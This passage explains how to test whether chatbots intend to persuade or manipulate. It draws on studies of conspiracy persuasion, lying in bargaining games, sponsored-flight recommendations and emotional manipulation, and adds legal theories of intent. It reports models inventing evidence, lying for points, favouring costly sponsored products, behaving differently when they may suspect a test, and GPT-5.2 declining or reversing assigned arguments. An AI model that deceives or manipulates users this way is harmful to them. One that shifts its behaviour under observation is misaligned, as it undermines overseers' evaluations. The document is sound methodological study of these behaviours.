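The most thorough test of this kind comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people with ratings between 25 and 75 continued, so everyone's belief had room to rise or fall. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. The conversation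 began with the participant's description of the theory and typically included four or five messages from the participant.

In three of the experiments, the model was instructed to build the most compelling case it could and argue as a confident expert, and it was allowed to invent evidence. The prompts for the two arms differed only in which side the model had to argue. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. The second and third used the standard version, and in the third the model was told to make only accurate claims. The fourth compared newer models from four companies.

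In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. These two results can be split into a part that follows the goal and a part that doesn't:

goal-following part = (13.6 + 12.1) / 2 = 12.85

constant part = (13.6 − 12.1) / 2 = 0.75

The goal-following part is the average distance belief moved towards whichever side the model was arguing. The constant part is the movement that both arms share, which would include second thoughts, the effect of discussing the theory at all, and any leaning the model has of its own. Here the constant part is close to zero. Costello and colleagues' estimate of the gap between the two effects implies that it is between about −0.5 and 2, so its difference from zero could easily be chance.

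The table applies the same split to six of the seven models and prompts they tested. A plus sign means belief in the theory rose.

| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it | Goal-following part | Constant part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 12.85 | +0.75 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 12.40 | −0.50 |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.55 | −10.98 | 7.77 | −3.22 |
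| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 20.15 | +3.05 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 20.70 | −4.60 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 19.70 | +1.20 |

In every row, the goal-following part is larger, usually by a wide margin. But the pattern of responses differed in a way the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

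### When the model will not switch sides

The instruction to use only accurate claims cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against it roughly unchanged. One reason is that in 14.8% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it made no attempt to. It often began by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. But even when the model did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the effect of the standard version. About 91% of the theories were false, so the model had less true material to use in arguing for them.

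The seventh model, GPT-5.2, did not fit the pattern in the table. When its prompt told it to promote a theory, it did so in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined outright in 15.6%. Belief fell by 14.0 points on average, so the model lowered belief under both goals.

A result like this shows the bank that the operator's goal isn't steering the model, but the model may still have aims of its own. GPT-5.2 might argue against conspiracy theories because its training gave it a habit of correcting errors, or because it was, in some sense, trying to leave people with accurate beliefs. Either would produce the same direction of influence in both arms, so a goal-reversal test could fail to distinguish a strong aim from a fixed habit.

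Researchers should therefore report two versions of the result, one for everyone they assigned to each arm and one for conversations in which the model pursued its assigned goal. The first version preserves the random assignment. The second is closer to the effect of the goal when the model acts on it, but the conversations in which the model complies may involve different theories or different people from those in which it refuses. To deal with this in the third experiment, Costello and colleagues also worked out which of the conversations against a theory would have gone ahead if the model had been asked to argue for it. When they compared only those conversations with the ones in which the model did argue for a theory, arguing for it still had the smaller effect.

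### Beliefs reversed but posts did not

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would publicly support it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a chatbot argued for it, the share rose by at most 8.8 points, and the rise was not clearly more than chance for any of the models. A goal can therefore reverse people's private beliefs without reversing what they are prepared to do in public, and a study that measured only one would not show this.

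The posts also help with a general concern about reversal tests. Participants may report whatever opinion they think the researchers want, and because the chatbot's side is a strong hint, their answers would reverse when its goal does. Costello and colleagues argue that participants doing this would have changed their posts too.

### What the missing arm would have added

None of the four experiments had an arm without a conversation. Costello and colleagues thought this acceptable because earlier studies with the same set-up had found almost no change in belief among people who talked with the AI about something unrelated. That is a fair reason to think that rating a theory twice doesn't change people's beliefs much. The 25.7-point gap between the arms of the first experiment doesn't depend on this assumption, because anything that affects both arms equally cancels out in the subtraction.

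The missing arm matters more for interpreting each side on its own. Let *c* be the change in belief after a conversation about the theory with a model that has no goal. Let *p* be what the goal of arguing for the theory adds, and *q* what the goal of arguing against it takes away. Then

*c* + *p* = 13.6

*c* − *q* = −12.1

These are two equations with three unknowns. If *c* is 0, the two goals have almost equal effects, 13.6 and 12.1. If *c* is −5, because GPT-4o tends to talk people out of conspiracy theories whatever its goal, the effects are 18.6 and 7.1. Both sets of values fit the data perfectly. The constant part of 0.75 equals *c* only if the two goals have equally large effects. An arm in which people talk about something unrelated would not settle this, because the model's leaning would show only in a conversation about the theory itself.

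### Rival candidates

Conspiracy theories are an awkward topic for a reversal test because the evidence is so lopsided. When standard GPT-4o promoted a theory, 22.8% of its checkable claims in support were false, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one. This gap may just reflect a shortage of true claims that support the theories, rather than a greater tendency to manipulate when promoting them. The test also raises an ethical problem, since half the participants hear a case for something that is probably false. Costello and colleagues followed those conversations with a second one, in which a new instance of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. After the first experiment, this left people's belief 5.8 points below where it had started.

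Elections allow a more balanced comparison. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) had chatbots argue for rival candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American trial, held two months before the 2024 presidential election, randomly assigned 2,306 people to a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed a chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. Randomising which candidate the chatbot supported also meant that the experiments would not shift opinion overall.

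The split needs both chatbots' effects on the same group, so the two American figures can't be used directly, because they describe different people. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), people who already preferred the chatbot's candidate came to like that candidate only slightly more. Suppose that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Trump voters 1 point further towards Trump. The goal-following part for these voters would be (1 + 3.9) / 2, or 2.45 points, and the constant part would be 1.45 points towards Harris. Committed Trump voters are already near the top of the scale and have little room to move up, so the constant part wouldn't mean that the model secretly favoured Harris. Costello and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting people who were unsure.

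Some of the chatbots' behaviour did not reverse cleanly. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though their prompts told them to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, see this as persuasion exploiting imbalances in what the models "know". They also note that about a third of the persuasive effect in the American trial remained a month later. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so these trials provide no evidence about covertness.

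### What a reversal leaves open

When reversing the model's goal also reverses its influence, researchers can rule out that the model always pushes people the same way. They can also be fairly confident that the prompt determined the direction of its influence. In the causal model, they have changed the prompt and observed the effect on the message and, through the message, on the person.

Passing the goal-reversal test does not establish that the model acted *in order to* change the person. If the enthusiastic savings chatbot were given the opposite goal, it would pitch the bank's cash account with the same false deadline to everyone, including customers who had already chosen that account. Ratings of the fund would fall where they had once risen, so the chatbot would pass the test even though it was still reciting a pitch. A language model instructed to "argue that this theory is true"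 may likewise just be completing an argument, much as a student in a debating club can argue either side without caring what the audience thinks. To find out whether the person's response matters to the system, researchers need to vary what the system gains from that response while keeping its instructions the same.

It is also unclear whose goal the test detects. The researchers wrote the goal into the prompt in all of these experiments, so the reversal may reflect the operator's intent more than the model's.

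### An arm with no goal

Suppose the bank runs its no-goal arm alongside the two opposed arms, to see what the model does when nobody tells it which side to take. The table keeps the earlier figures for changes in customers' ratings and adds one for the arm where the model's goal is to talk customers out of the fund.

| Arm | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Goal of selling the fund | +11 |
| No goal | +7 |
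| Goal of talking customers out of the fund | −1 |
| No conversation | +3 |

Using only the two opposed arms, the bank would calculate a goal-following part of 6 points and a constant part of 5. Compared with the no-goal arm, however, the two goals have unequal effects, since the sales goal adds 4 points and the opposite goal subtracts 8.

If each goal moves ratings by the same amount, comparing one goal with no goal takes about four times as many people per arm as comparing two opposed goals. The difference between the opposed arms is twice the difference between either of them and the no-goal arm, and the sample needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference. A bank that needs 200 customers in each of the opposed arms would need about 800 in each arm to measure one goal's effect against no goal.

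Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, ran something close to this design with 1,912 Americans. Participants read short accounts of two historical events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968, then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read one that GPT-4o wrote with a liberal framing, a conservative framing or no political instructions. The average answers, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), were 3.47 for Wikipedia, 3.67 for the liberal version, 3.36 for the conservative version and 3.57 for the version without political instructions.

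The midpoint of the two slanted versions is about 3.52, only 0.05 above Wikipedia, so a study with just those arms might have concluded that GPT-4o had almost no leaning of its own. The version without political instructions was 0.10 above Wikipedia, which was unlikely to be due to chance. Measured from that version, the conservative framing moved readers by 0.21 and the liberal framing by 0.10. These differences are small on a five-point scale, and participants read a text rather than talking with a chatbot. Wikipedia's account may also be slanted. Still, this is direct evidence that a model with no persuasive goal can move people's opinions, and that a study comparing only opposed goals can miss the effect.

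Conversations can have the same effect. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six leading models. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals and the rest talked about travel. The models had only minimal prompting to act as discussion partners, yet the policy conversations shifted people's views significantly more than the travel ones did. The shifts were modest compared with those in studies that told models to persuade, and they barely differed between the six models.

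The changes resembled those in earlier deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the same proposals with one another. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the influence was broadly beneficial, but they caution that models may produce the same changes through a different process. For the bank, a rise in the no-goal arm may likewise have an innocent explanation, since the fund may be a good one and customers may have learned something.

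Other studies give models no goal and count the persuasive techniques they use. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated conversations between five models and users who wanted advice or information. Of 7,657 replies by models with no instruction to persuade, all but three contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of the popular human answers to the same questions on Reddit. But the count is very broad, and the most common technique, in 68.9% of the replies, was an appeal to logic. Time pressure, the tactic behind the savings chatbots' false deadline, was rare or absent in the models' replies, although the human answers did use it. It would therefore be unusual enough to investigate if the bank's no-goal chatbot began inventing deadlines.

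Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, took a persuasion benchmark and removed the instruction to persuade people of its claims. In conversations with simulated users who doubted the claims, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, still argued for 91% of the harmless factual claims and about 23% of the conspiracy theories, but for none of the plainly harmful claims. The benchmark counted only attempts to argue *for* a claim, so a model that argued hard against one would have scored zero. Studies that test models without a persuasion goal should record attempts in both directions.

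The same study shows that a no-goal result can change with further training. Chang and colleagues trained the model on about 1,000 persuasive arguments about harmless topics, leaving out every deceptive one. Afterwards it argued for 59% of the conspiracy theories, still without any instruction to persuade. If the bank fine-tunes its chatbot on sales conversations after the trial, the bank will have to run the no-goal arm again.

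## Varying payoffs and instructions separately

Goal-reversal tests change only the chatbot's instructions, such as "Sell the fund," while payoff-variation tests change only the information it gets about what somebody stands to gain, such as "The bank earns $50 whenever a customer buys the fund."

In the causal influence model, the chatbot can see the instruction when it decides what to say, and the payoff is part of the equation that turns the customer's choice into a score. If a chatbot talks up the fund to get the sale, changing that equation should change how it talks. The enthusiastic chatbot, which pitches out of habit, should keep pitching the same way.

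### Crossing instructions with payoffs

Many experiments change payoffs and instructions at the same time, as Sabour and colleagues did when they gave their assistants a harmful option to promote and points for succeeding.

A factorial design runs every combination. Suppose the bank does this and records how far customers' ratings of the fund rise.

| | Fund earns the bank nothing extra | Fund earns the bank $50 per sale |
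|---|---|---|
| No instruction to sell | +7 | +8 |
| Instruction to sell | +11 | +16 |

A study with only the top-left and bottom-right arms would find a 9-point effect. A study with all four would also find that the instruction alone adds 4 points, the payoff alone adds 1, and the other 4 appear only when the chatbot has both. Statisticians call these last 4 points an interaction, calculated here as (16 − 11) − (8 − 7). In this example, the payoff adds 5 points when the chatbot has the instruction but only 1 when it doesn't.

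Instructions can also differ in more than one way. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), which studies language models in a guessing game, treats the strength of an instruction as a separate factor from whether it tells the model to ignore its other instructions.

### Why a bigger payoff may change nothing

Suppose that an honest conversation sells the fund to 40% of customers and one with a false deadline sells it to 60%. If the chatbot earns 10 points per sale, honesty earns 4 points per customer on average and the false deadline earns 6. At 100 points per sale, they earn 40 and 60. The false deadline earns more in both cases, so a chatbot that aims only to maximise points has no reason to change its behaviour when the payoff goes up tenfold. Unchanged behaviour therefore wouldn't show how strongly, if at all, the chatbot was pursuing the sale.

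Changing the payoff can change the chatbot's best policy only if false deadlines carry a penalty. If each one loses the chatbot 5 points, a false deadline is worth 1 point at the low payoff and 55 at the high one, compared with 4 and 40 for honesty. The deadline adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a sale, so the best policy switches when a sale is worth 25 points, because 20% of 25 equals the 5-point penalty. A payoff-variation test is informative when its levels fall on both sides of such a switching point.

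### Fines for lying in a bargaining game

The largest study to cross these factors comes from Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*. They ran six language models through six environments, 13,590 scenarios in all, and varied three things:

- **Framing**, with five levels. These run from an instruction to be honest, through no instruction, to explicit permission to mislead.
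- **Incentive**, with three levels: none, moderate and high.
- **Difficulty**, with three levels, which set how far the model needs manipulation in order to succeed.

One environment is a bargaining game in which two copies of the same model split 100 tokens. Each token has a private value to each player, say 1 point to one and 80 to the other. After three rounds of talk, both players state a value and receive tokens in proportion to it, so overstating gets a player more tokens. The researchers vary the penalty for misstatement between 0, 80 and 250 points, and count any overstatement of more than 10% as a lie.

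The rules make it possible to work out when lying pays. Let a token be worth *v* to one player and *w* to the other, and suppose the other player is honest. Telling the truth earns 100*v*/(*v* + *w*) tokens worth *v* each. An enormous overstatement earns nearly all 100 tokens. The most a player can gain by lying is therefore

100*v* − 100*v*²/(*v* + *w*) = 100*vw*/(*v* + *w*)

The table applies this to three of the pairs of values in the study.

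| Value of a token to each player | Most either can gain by lying | Does lying pay at a penalty of 80? | At 250? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 67 | No | No |
| 1 and 100 | 99 | Only with a huge overstatement | No |
| 3 and 10 | 231 | Yes | No |

No pair in the study offers a gain above 231, so the top penalty makes every lie a loss against an honest opponent.

Zaman and colleagues summarise each factor by a standardised slope. The slope measures how steeply the rate of lying changes from one level to the next, averaged over the six models and ignoring direction. It was 0.250 for the penalty, 0.112 for framing and 0.034 for difficulty. The comparison held under two other wordings of the framing prompts. But it depends on how far apart the researchers set the levels, since a top penalty of 20 points would presumably have deterred fewer lies.

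Two models in this game resemble the savings chatbots. Llama 3.3 70B lied in 9.5% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 11.9%, so a study of propensity would rate them about the same. But Claude's lying depended on the payoff much more than Llama's did. The slope for the penalty was −0.159 for Claude and −0.022 for Llama. At a penalty of 250, Claude and the four other reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, almost stopped lying. Llama, the only one of the six models that does not reason this way, kept lying at nearly the same rate.

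Comparing individual pairs of values gives a sharper test than the slopes, which average over the pairs. A model that calculates its payoffs should keep lying at a penalty of 80 when the values are 3 and 10, but stop when they are 1 and 2. A model that takes the word "penalty" as a sign that lying is forbidden should stop in both cases.

### Promises and facts

The same three factors mattered very differently in the other environments.

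| Environment | What the model can misrepresent | Framing | Incentive | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | How much it values the tokens | 0.112 | 0.250 | 0.034 |
| Village commons | What it will pay into a shared pool | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| Inbox triage | How it handles a user's email | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Debate | Whether a claim is true | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| Sales | A product's flaws | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.087 |
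| Committee | The merits of a candidate | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.603 |

(The environments use different measures, so only comparisons within a row mean much.)

Zaman and colleagues divide the environments into promise tasks (the first three) and fact tasks (the last three). In the promise tasks, the model misrepresents or conceals what it will do. Framing or incentive had the largest slope in every promise task, and difficulty had the largest in every fact task. They developed the division on five environments, then correctly predicted the result for inbox triage before running it.

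The statistical support is weaker than this pattern suggests. For each of the 36 combinations of model and environment, the researchers calculated how far the effect of difficulty exceeded the larger of the other two effects. The average was 0.440 higher in fact tasks than in promise tasks. But six models playing the same game do not provide six independent tests of a theory about games, so the researchers treated each environment as a cluster. This gave a p-value of 0.106, which means that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if fact and promise tasks did not differ. They describe the gap as surviving the test, but it misses the usual 0.05 threshold. In the fact tasks, the average was 0.285 and the median only 0.053, which suggests that a few large values, probably from the committee task, account for much of the gap.

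Difficulty is the hardest of the three factors to interpret in a study of intent. A seller that misleads to make sales should mislead more when the truth would lose the sale, as with a defective product. But a seller that glosses over flaws out of habit will also give more misleading answers about a product with more flaws.

Models that manipulated a lot in one environment did not reliably do so in another. The researchers ranked the models in each of the first five environments and calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings, which is 1 when they agree and −1 when one reverses the other. The average over the ten pairs was 0.055. Between debate and sales it was −0.54, so models that manipulated more in one tended to manipulate less in the other. Each correlation is imprecise because there were only six models, but the bank still could not safely assume that a model that bargained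 honestly would sell honestly.

Zaman and colleagues treat manipulation as a property of the models' outputs and make no claim about intentions or beliefs. Their bargaining result is still the kind of evidence a claim about intention would need, because the penalty changed which action was best and five models changed their behaviour accordingly.

### Are stated payoffs inert?

Zaman and colleagues' practical lesson for developers is that a performance incentive written into a prompt has no effect unless it also changes the structure of the task. In the sales task, offering 100 points per sale produced about as much misleading behavior as not tracking performance at all.

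Their own results are less clear-cut. They group the committee task, which had the second-largest incentive slope, with bargaining as a task where the incentive changed the structure, but their appendix lists its incentive as verbal, with no change in the underlying reward. In inbox triage, the average slope was only 0.079, but two models responded strongly to a verbal incentive, Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.203) and Grok 4 (0.187). *DecepEval* (2026) found that in tasks where the model uses software tools, incentives induced the most deception in eight of nine models, while pressure induced the least in seven of them.

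The argument about switching points offers a simpler explanation for the sales result. The same sales pitch is best whether a sale earns 10 points or 100, so a seller intent on selling would have had no reason to change it. In the bargaining game, by contrast, the penalty made lying a bad strategy.

### Sponsored flights

Advertising gives researchers a natural way to vary payoffs, because a company can earn more from one product than from another. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as travel assistants on a booking website. Each model saw two flights, one from a randomly chosen sponsoring airline for $1,200 to $1,500 and one from another airline for $500 to $699. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

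The prompt asked the model to "prioritize displaying flights" from the sponsors. Wu and colleagues call this a suggestion that leaves the model free to decide, and they take the results as showing each model's default stance between customer and company. The wide variation between models supports them, since it shows that the instruction did not dictate the answer. Wu and colleagues also found no significant difference with two rewordings, which they regard as further evidence of a stable tendency. But the rewordings were "try to guide customers towards purchasing" sponsored flights and a guideline to "favour" them. Both still asked the model to promote the sponsors, so a model that simply did what the operator asked would have been equally consistent.

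They then added a payoff. One more sentence in the prompt said that the company would receive a commission of 1%, 10% or 20% on sponsored tickets, and the researchers also varied the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They fitted the model

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ × *r* × *c*ₛ)

where σ converts any number into a probability, *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and the other flight, *w* is the customer's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. The first term, α, is the model's leaning towards the sponsor whatever the numbers. β shows how much it responds to the cost to the customer and γ how much it responds to the company's gain. Most models had a substantial leaning towards the sponsor and responded to the customer's wealth, but their response to the commission was small and inconsistent. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro had a β of 2.57 and a γ of 0.01.

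In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to twelve models, ten of which were not in the original. They repeated the commission test on one of the twelve, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 100 trials per cell. The table gives the share of trials in which the model recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
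| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Raising the commission on a $1,350 ticket from 1% to 20% increases the company's income from $13.50 to $270, but it changed the model's recommendations by 5 points or less, in no consistent direction. Changing the customer's wealth shifted them by 78 to 80 points. The wealth result shows that the model could respond to numbers in its prompt, so a general inability to do so can't explain why the commission had so little effect.

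(The paper also reports that its estimate of GPT-3.5's leaning, 0.81, nearly matches the original 0.86. The two figures seem to be on different scales, since the first is a log-odds that corresponds to a probability of about 69% and the second already looks like a probability.)

Instructions had much larger effects on the same model. Maier and colleagues added a short request from the customer to list the flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The share of sponsored recommendations from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61% to 0%. Across the ten new models, it fell from 47% to 1%.

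The design doesn't quite establish that the models were following orders and had no interest in the company's gain. Every prompt with a commission also contained the request to favour sponsors, so no arm had the payoff without the instruction. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the instructions, telling models to serve only the customer, only the company or both equally, but they didn't state a commission. The commission also goes to the company, and the prompts don't specify how much the model should value the company's income.

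### A stated interest without an order

Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, comes closer to separating the two. In this test, one language model asks a simulated shopper a question about what they want from a product. A second model, which knows nothing about sponsorship, recommends one of two products on the basis of the answer. The first model received one of three prompts:

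- a neutral one, which asked for a useful question
- a soft commercial one, which said that the platform benefits from one of the products but told the model to remain helpful
- a targeted one, which told the model to ask about the sponsored product's strong point and leave out its rival's

The second model recommended the sponsored product in 40% of cases after the neutral prompt. The soft prompt, which stated the platform's interest, changed none of the 40 recommendations. The targeted prompt's explicit instruction changed 12, raising the rate to 70%, and reduced the simulated shopper's utility by an average of 0.055 on a scale Li invented.

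Li gives the interval for the soft prompt's effect on utility as exactly zero to zero, because none of the 40 cases changed. But the test is too small to rule out an effect. A prompt that changed 7% of recommendations would still leave all 40 unchanged about one time in 20. The cases come from only 20 distinct contexts, which weakens the evidence further. The soft prompt also told the model to stay helpful, so it combined a payoff with an instruction that worked against that payoff.

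*CogManip*, a benchmark by Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), shows how easily an experiment on instructions can look like one on payoffs. It describes one part as perturbing the model's "objective function", but the researchers did this by giving DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 additional prompts in 1,000 conversations each with a simulated user. A benign prompt told the model to respect the user's autonomy, and a negative one told it to prioritize a specific outcome, such as making the user more dependent. A second AI scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies.

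With the negative prompt, DeepSeek's score for fostering dependency rose by 0.70 and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. With the benign prompt, they fell by 1.41 and 1.03. Users' resistance to GPT-5.4 barely changed. These prompts change the model's instructions but not its payoffs. The standard prompt already contained a hidden performance target and a description of the user's weaknesses, so the model had a goal even at baseline. DeepSeek's score for fabricating facts fell under both prompts, by 0.47 and 0.60. Adding any instruction at all may have caused that drop, and a neutral prompt of the same length would have tested for this. The scores are also rough, since the AI judge's totals correlated only 0.46 with those of human annotators.

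### What a payoff in a prompt can and cannot do

*Artificial Effort* (2026), a study of how language models perform paid tasks, varies a verbal offer of money for each correct answer separately from a request to simulate human behaviour. The paper makes explicit that no money changes hands. If the offer improves performance, the model may be imitating a person who works harder for pay. The penalties in the bargaining game were also only numbers in a prompt. Training reward is the payoff that directly shapes a model, and changing it takes a different experiment.

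Varying the payoff in a prompt can still show whether a model adjusts its behaviour to an outcome's value, but several other factors can produce the same data.

**The payoff works as an instruction.** A chatbot that reads "the bank earns a commission on the fund" may reasonably infer that the bank wants it to sell the fund. Inbox triage has an extreme case at the high level, where the prompt says that messages on a certain topic count against the model's performance. This is close to asking the model to hide them. If a model is following an implied instruction, its behaviour should jump when the payoff first appears and change little as the payoff grows, whereas a model responding to the payoff itself should change its behaviour at the switching point. The bank can check by adding an arm where the prompt says the bank earns the same commission whichever product the customer buys. This prompt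 still mentions commission but gives no reason to favour the fund, so if the chatbot promotes the fund anyway, the mention of money was a cue.

The model may suspect a test, since an offer of 100 points per sale sounds like an exercise. It may then behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody will be hurt. Zaman and colleagues did not measure this. One possible sign is an effect that grows and then reverses as the prompts become more blatant. In inbox triage, GPT-5.5 suppressed some messages when the prompt hinted that it should handle them quietly, but none on average when the prompt openly allowed it to hide them. Suspicion could explain this, but so could a habit of refusing openly improper requests. More realistic wording and a search of the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested would help distinguish these explanations.

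**The model can't work out the payoff.** Llama may have been indifferent to the penalty because it had no interest in the tokens, or because it never did the arithmetic. Zaman and colleagues favour the second explanation. A control task can test it by using the same numbers in a choice without deception, such as whether to accept a deal with a 250-point fee. If the model fails this arithmetic test, its flat response to the penalty is not evidence about intent.

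**The behaviour is already at its limit.** A model that always recommends the sponsor can't do so more often when the commission rises. In Wu and colleagues' results, Grok 3 without reasoning had a baseline leaning of 1.00 and a γ of 229, hundreds of times larger than most others. That estimate is meaningless because there was almost no variation to fit. Claude 4.5 Opus never recommended the sponsored flight in this test and had zeros throughout. Checking what a model recommends without a goal, as Jiang and colleagues do, would reveal this problem, and the bank could then choose a fund that its chatbot recommends about half the time.

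The choice of judge can change the results more than a change in payoff does. Maier and colleagues had three AI judges label the same 1,000 replies, and the judges counted 47%, 65% and 71% of them as recommending the sponsor. Differences that large could easily hide a payoff effect of 5 percentage points, so one judge should score every arm without knowing which arm a reply came from.

The bank's final design would therefore cross the instruction to sell with two payoffs on either side of a switching point, and add the same-commission arm and the arithmetic check. Suppose that, with the instruction held constant, the chatbot uses false deadlines in 30% of conversations when they are worth the cost and in 5% when they are not. Suppose also that it passes the arithmetic check and uses false deadlines in 5% of conversations when every product earns the same commission. Neither a fixed habit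 nor the mere mention of money would explain that pattern. The chatbot could still be adjusting to the payoff without needing the customer to believe the deadline, for instance because it has learned to use urgent language when the stakes are high. Researchers can test for this by varying whether the customer's belief affects the payoff, as in signalling games with changed payoffs.

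## Testing whether influence is a means or a side effect

A chatbot that has merely learned to write urgently when the stakes are high would use false deadlines even with a customer it could not hurry. Researchers can test for this by changing the link between the customer and the chatbot's objective. They can guarantee the sale in advance, or ensure that nothing the chatbot writes can affect it.

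Both tests detect means. People disagree about whether a system also intends its foreseen side effects, which it expects but doesn't need.

### Do expected side effects count?

Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if the insurance money were certain to arrive anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. So by their definition, he intended the payout but not the damage to the car.

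Criminal law can be stricter and treat some side effects as intended. In England and Wales, under the House of Lords' decision in *R v Woollin* (1998), jurors may infer intention only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant realised this. The US Model Penal Code, which many states have adopted in part, has a similar category of acting "knowingly". Ashton follows the law and counts near-certain side effects as obliquely intended.

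The Woollin direction has a gap, which Ashton illustrates with the man who bombs a plane for the insurance. If his bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the passengers' deaths are far from certain when he plants it. But they are certain if his plan works. Ashton's formal version therefore has two conditions, either of which is enough, with a threshold *C* that a court or researcher would set close to 1:

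P(side effect, given the action) > *C*

P(side effect, given the action and the intended result) > *C*

The deaths fail the first condition, at 1.5%, and pass the second, at 100%.

The same calculation works for a chatbot. Suppose a false deadline persuades 60% of customers to buy the fund, and 97% of those buyers, but no other customers, lose a bonus on the savings account they took the money from. Then 58% of all customers who hear the deadline lose the bonus. With *C* at 0.95, the 97% rate among buyers means that the chatbot obliquely intended the loss, provided that it intended the sale and its own estimates were close to these figures. On Ward and colleagues' definition, it did not intend the loss, because the lost bonus does not help its score.

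The case for counting side effects is that the customer loses the bonus either way. Excusing the chatbot because its score ignores her losses seems to reward the bank for choosing that score carelessly. The case against is that oblique intent covers too much. A dentist is practically certain to cause pain when pulling a tooth, and a father who throws his child from a burning building to save her life knows the fall will injure her. Courts and legal writers handle such cases with exceptions and separate defences.

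The distinction also helps predict a system's behavior. A chatbot that can no longer use false deadlines may look for another way to hurry customers, but not for another way to make them lose their bonus. A study can report both results if it keeps them separate. However, oblique intent depends on what the system foresaw, and the two tests below provide no evidence about that.

### The problem of closeness

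It can be hard to say whether an effect is a means even when everyone agrees on the facts. Philosophers have argued about this when discussing the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a harm as a side effect of doing good is sometimes permissible when causing it as a means would not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the usual pair of examples. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians will die.

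*Two Cheers for "Closeness"* (Delaney, 2006) discusses Jonathan Bennett's objection that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to *look* dead. Delaney replies that the bomber makes them look dead by killing them, so the killing is still a step in the plan. A case from Mark Johnston is harder to answer. The enemy is sealed in a fortress and can see only screens that show whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian areas. The enemy surrenders because of the explosions on the screens, and the deaths contribute nothing. Strictly speaking, the deaths are a side effect, but few people would accept that verdict on the bomber.

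Delaney suggests that some effects are so closely linked that a rational agent cannot intend one without intending the other. But he concedes that nobody has turned this closeness into a precise standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports no clear resolution either.

Chatbots raise both problems. The customer's false belief is what makes her hurry, so Delaney's reply to Bennett also answers the objection that the savings chatbot needs her to hurry but doesn't need her to believe anything false. Now suppose the bank scores the chatbot with a program that counts urgent phrases in the transcript. The false deadline raises the score whether or not the customer believes it, so her belief has the same role as the deaths in Johnston's case. A test for means will class her belief as a side effect, and readers who find that unsatisfactory will need the oblique definition.

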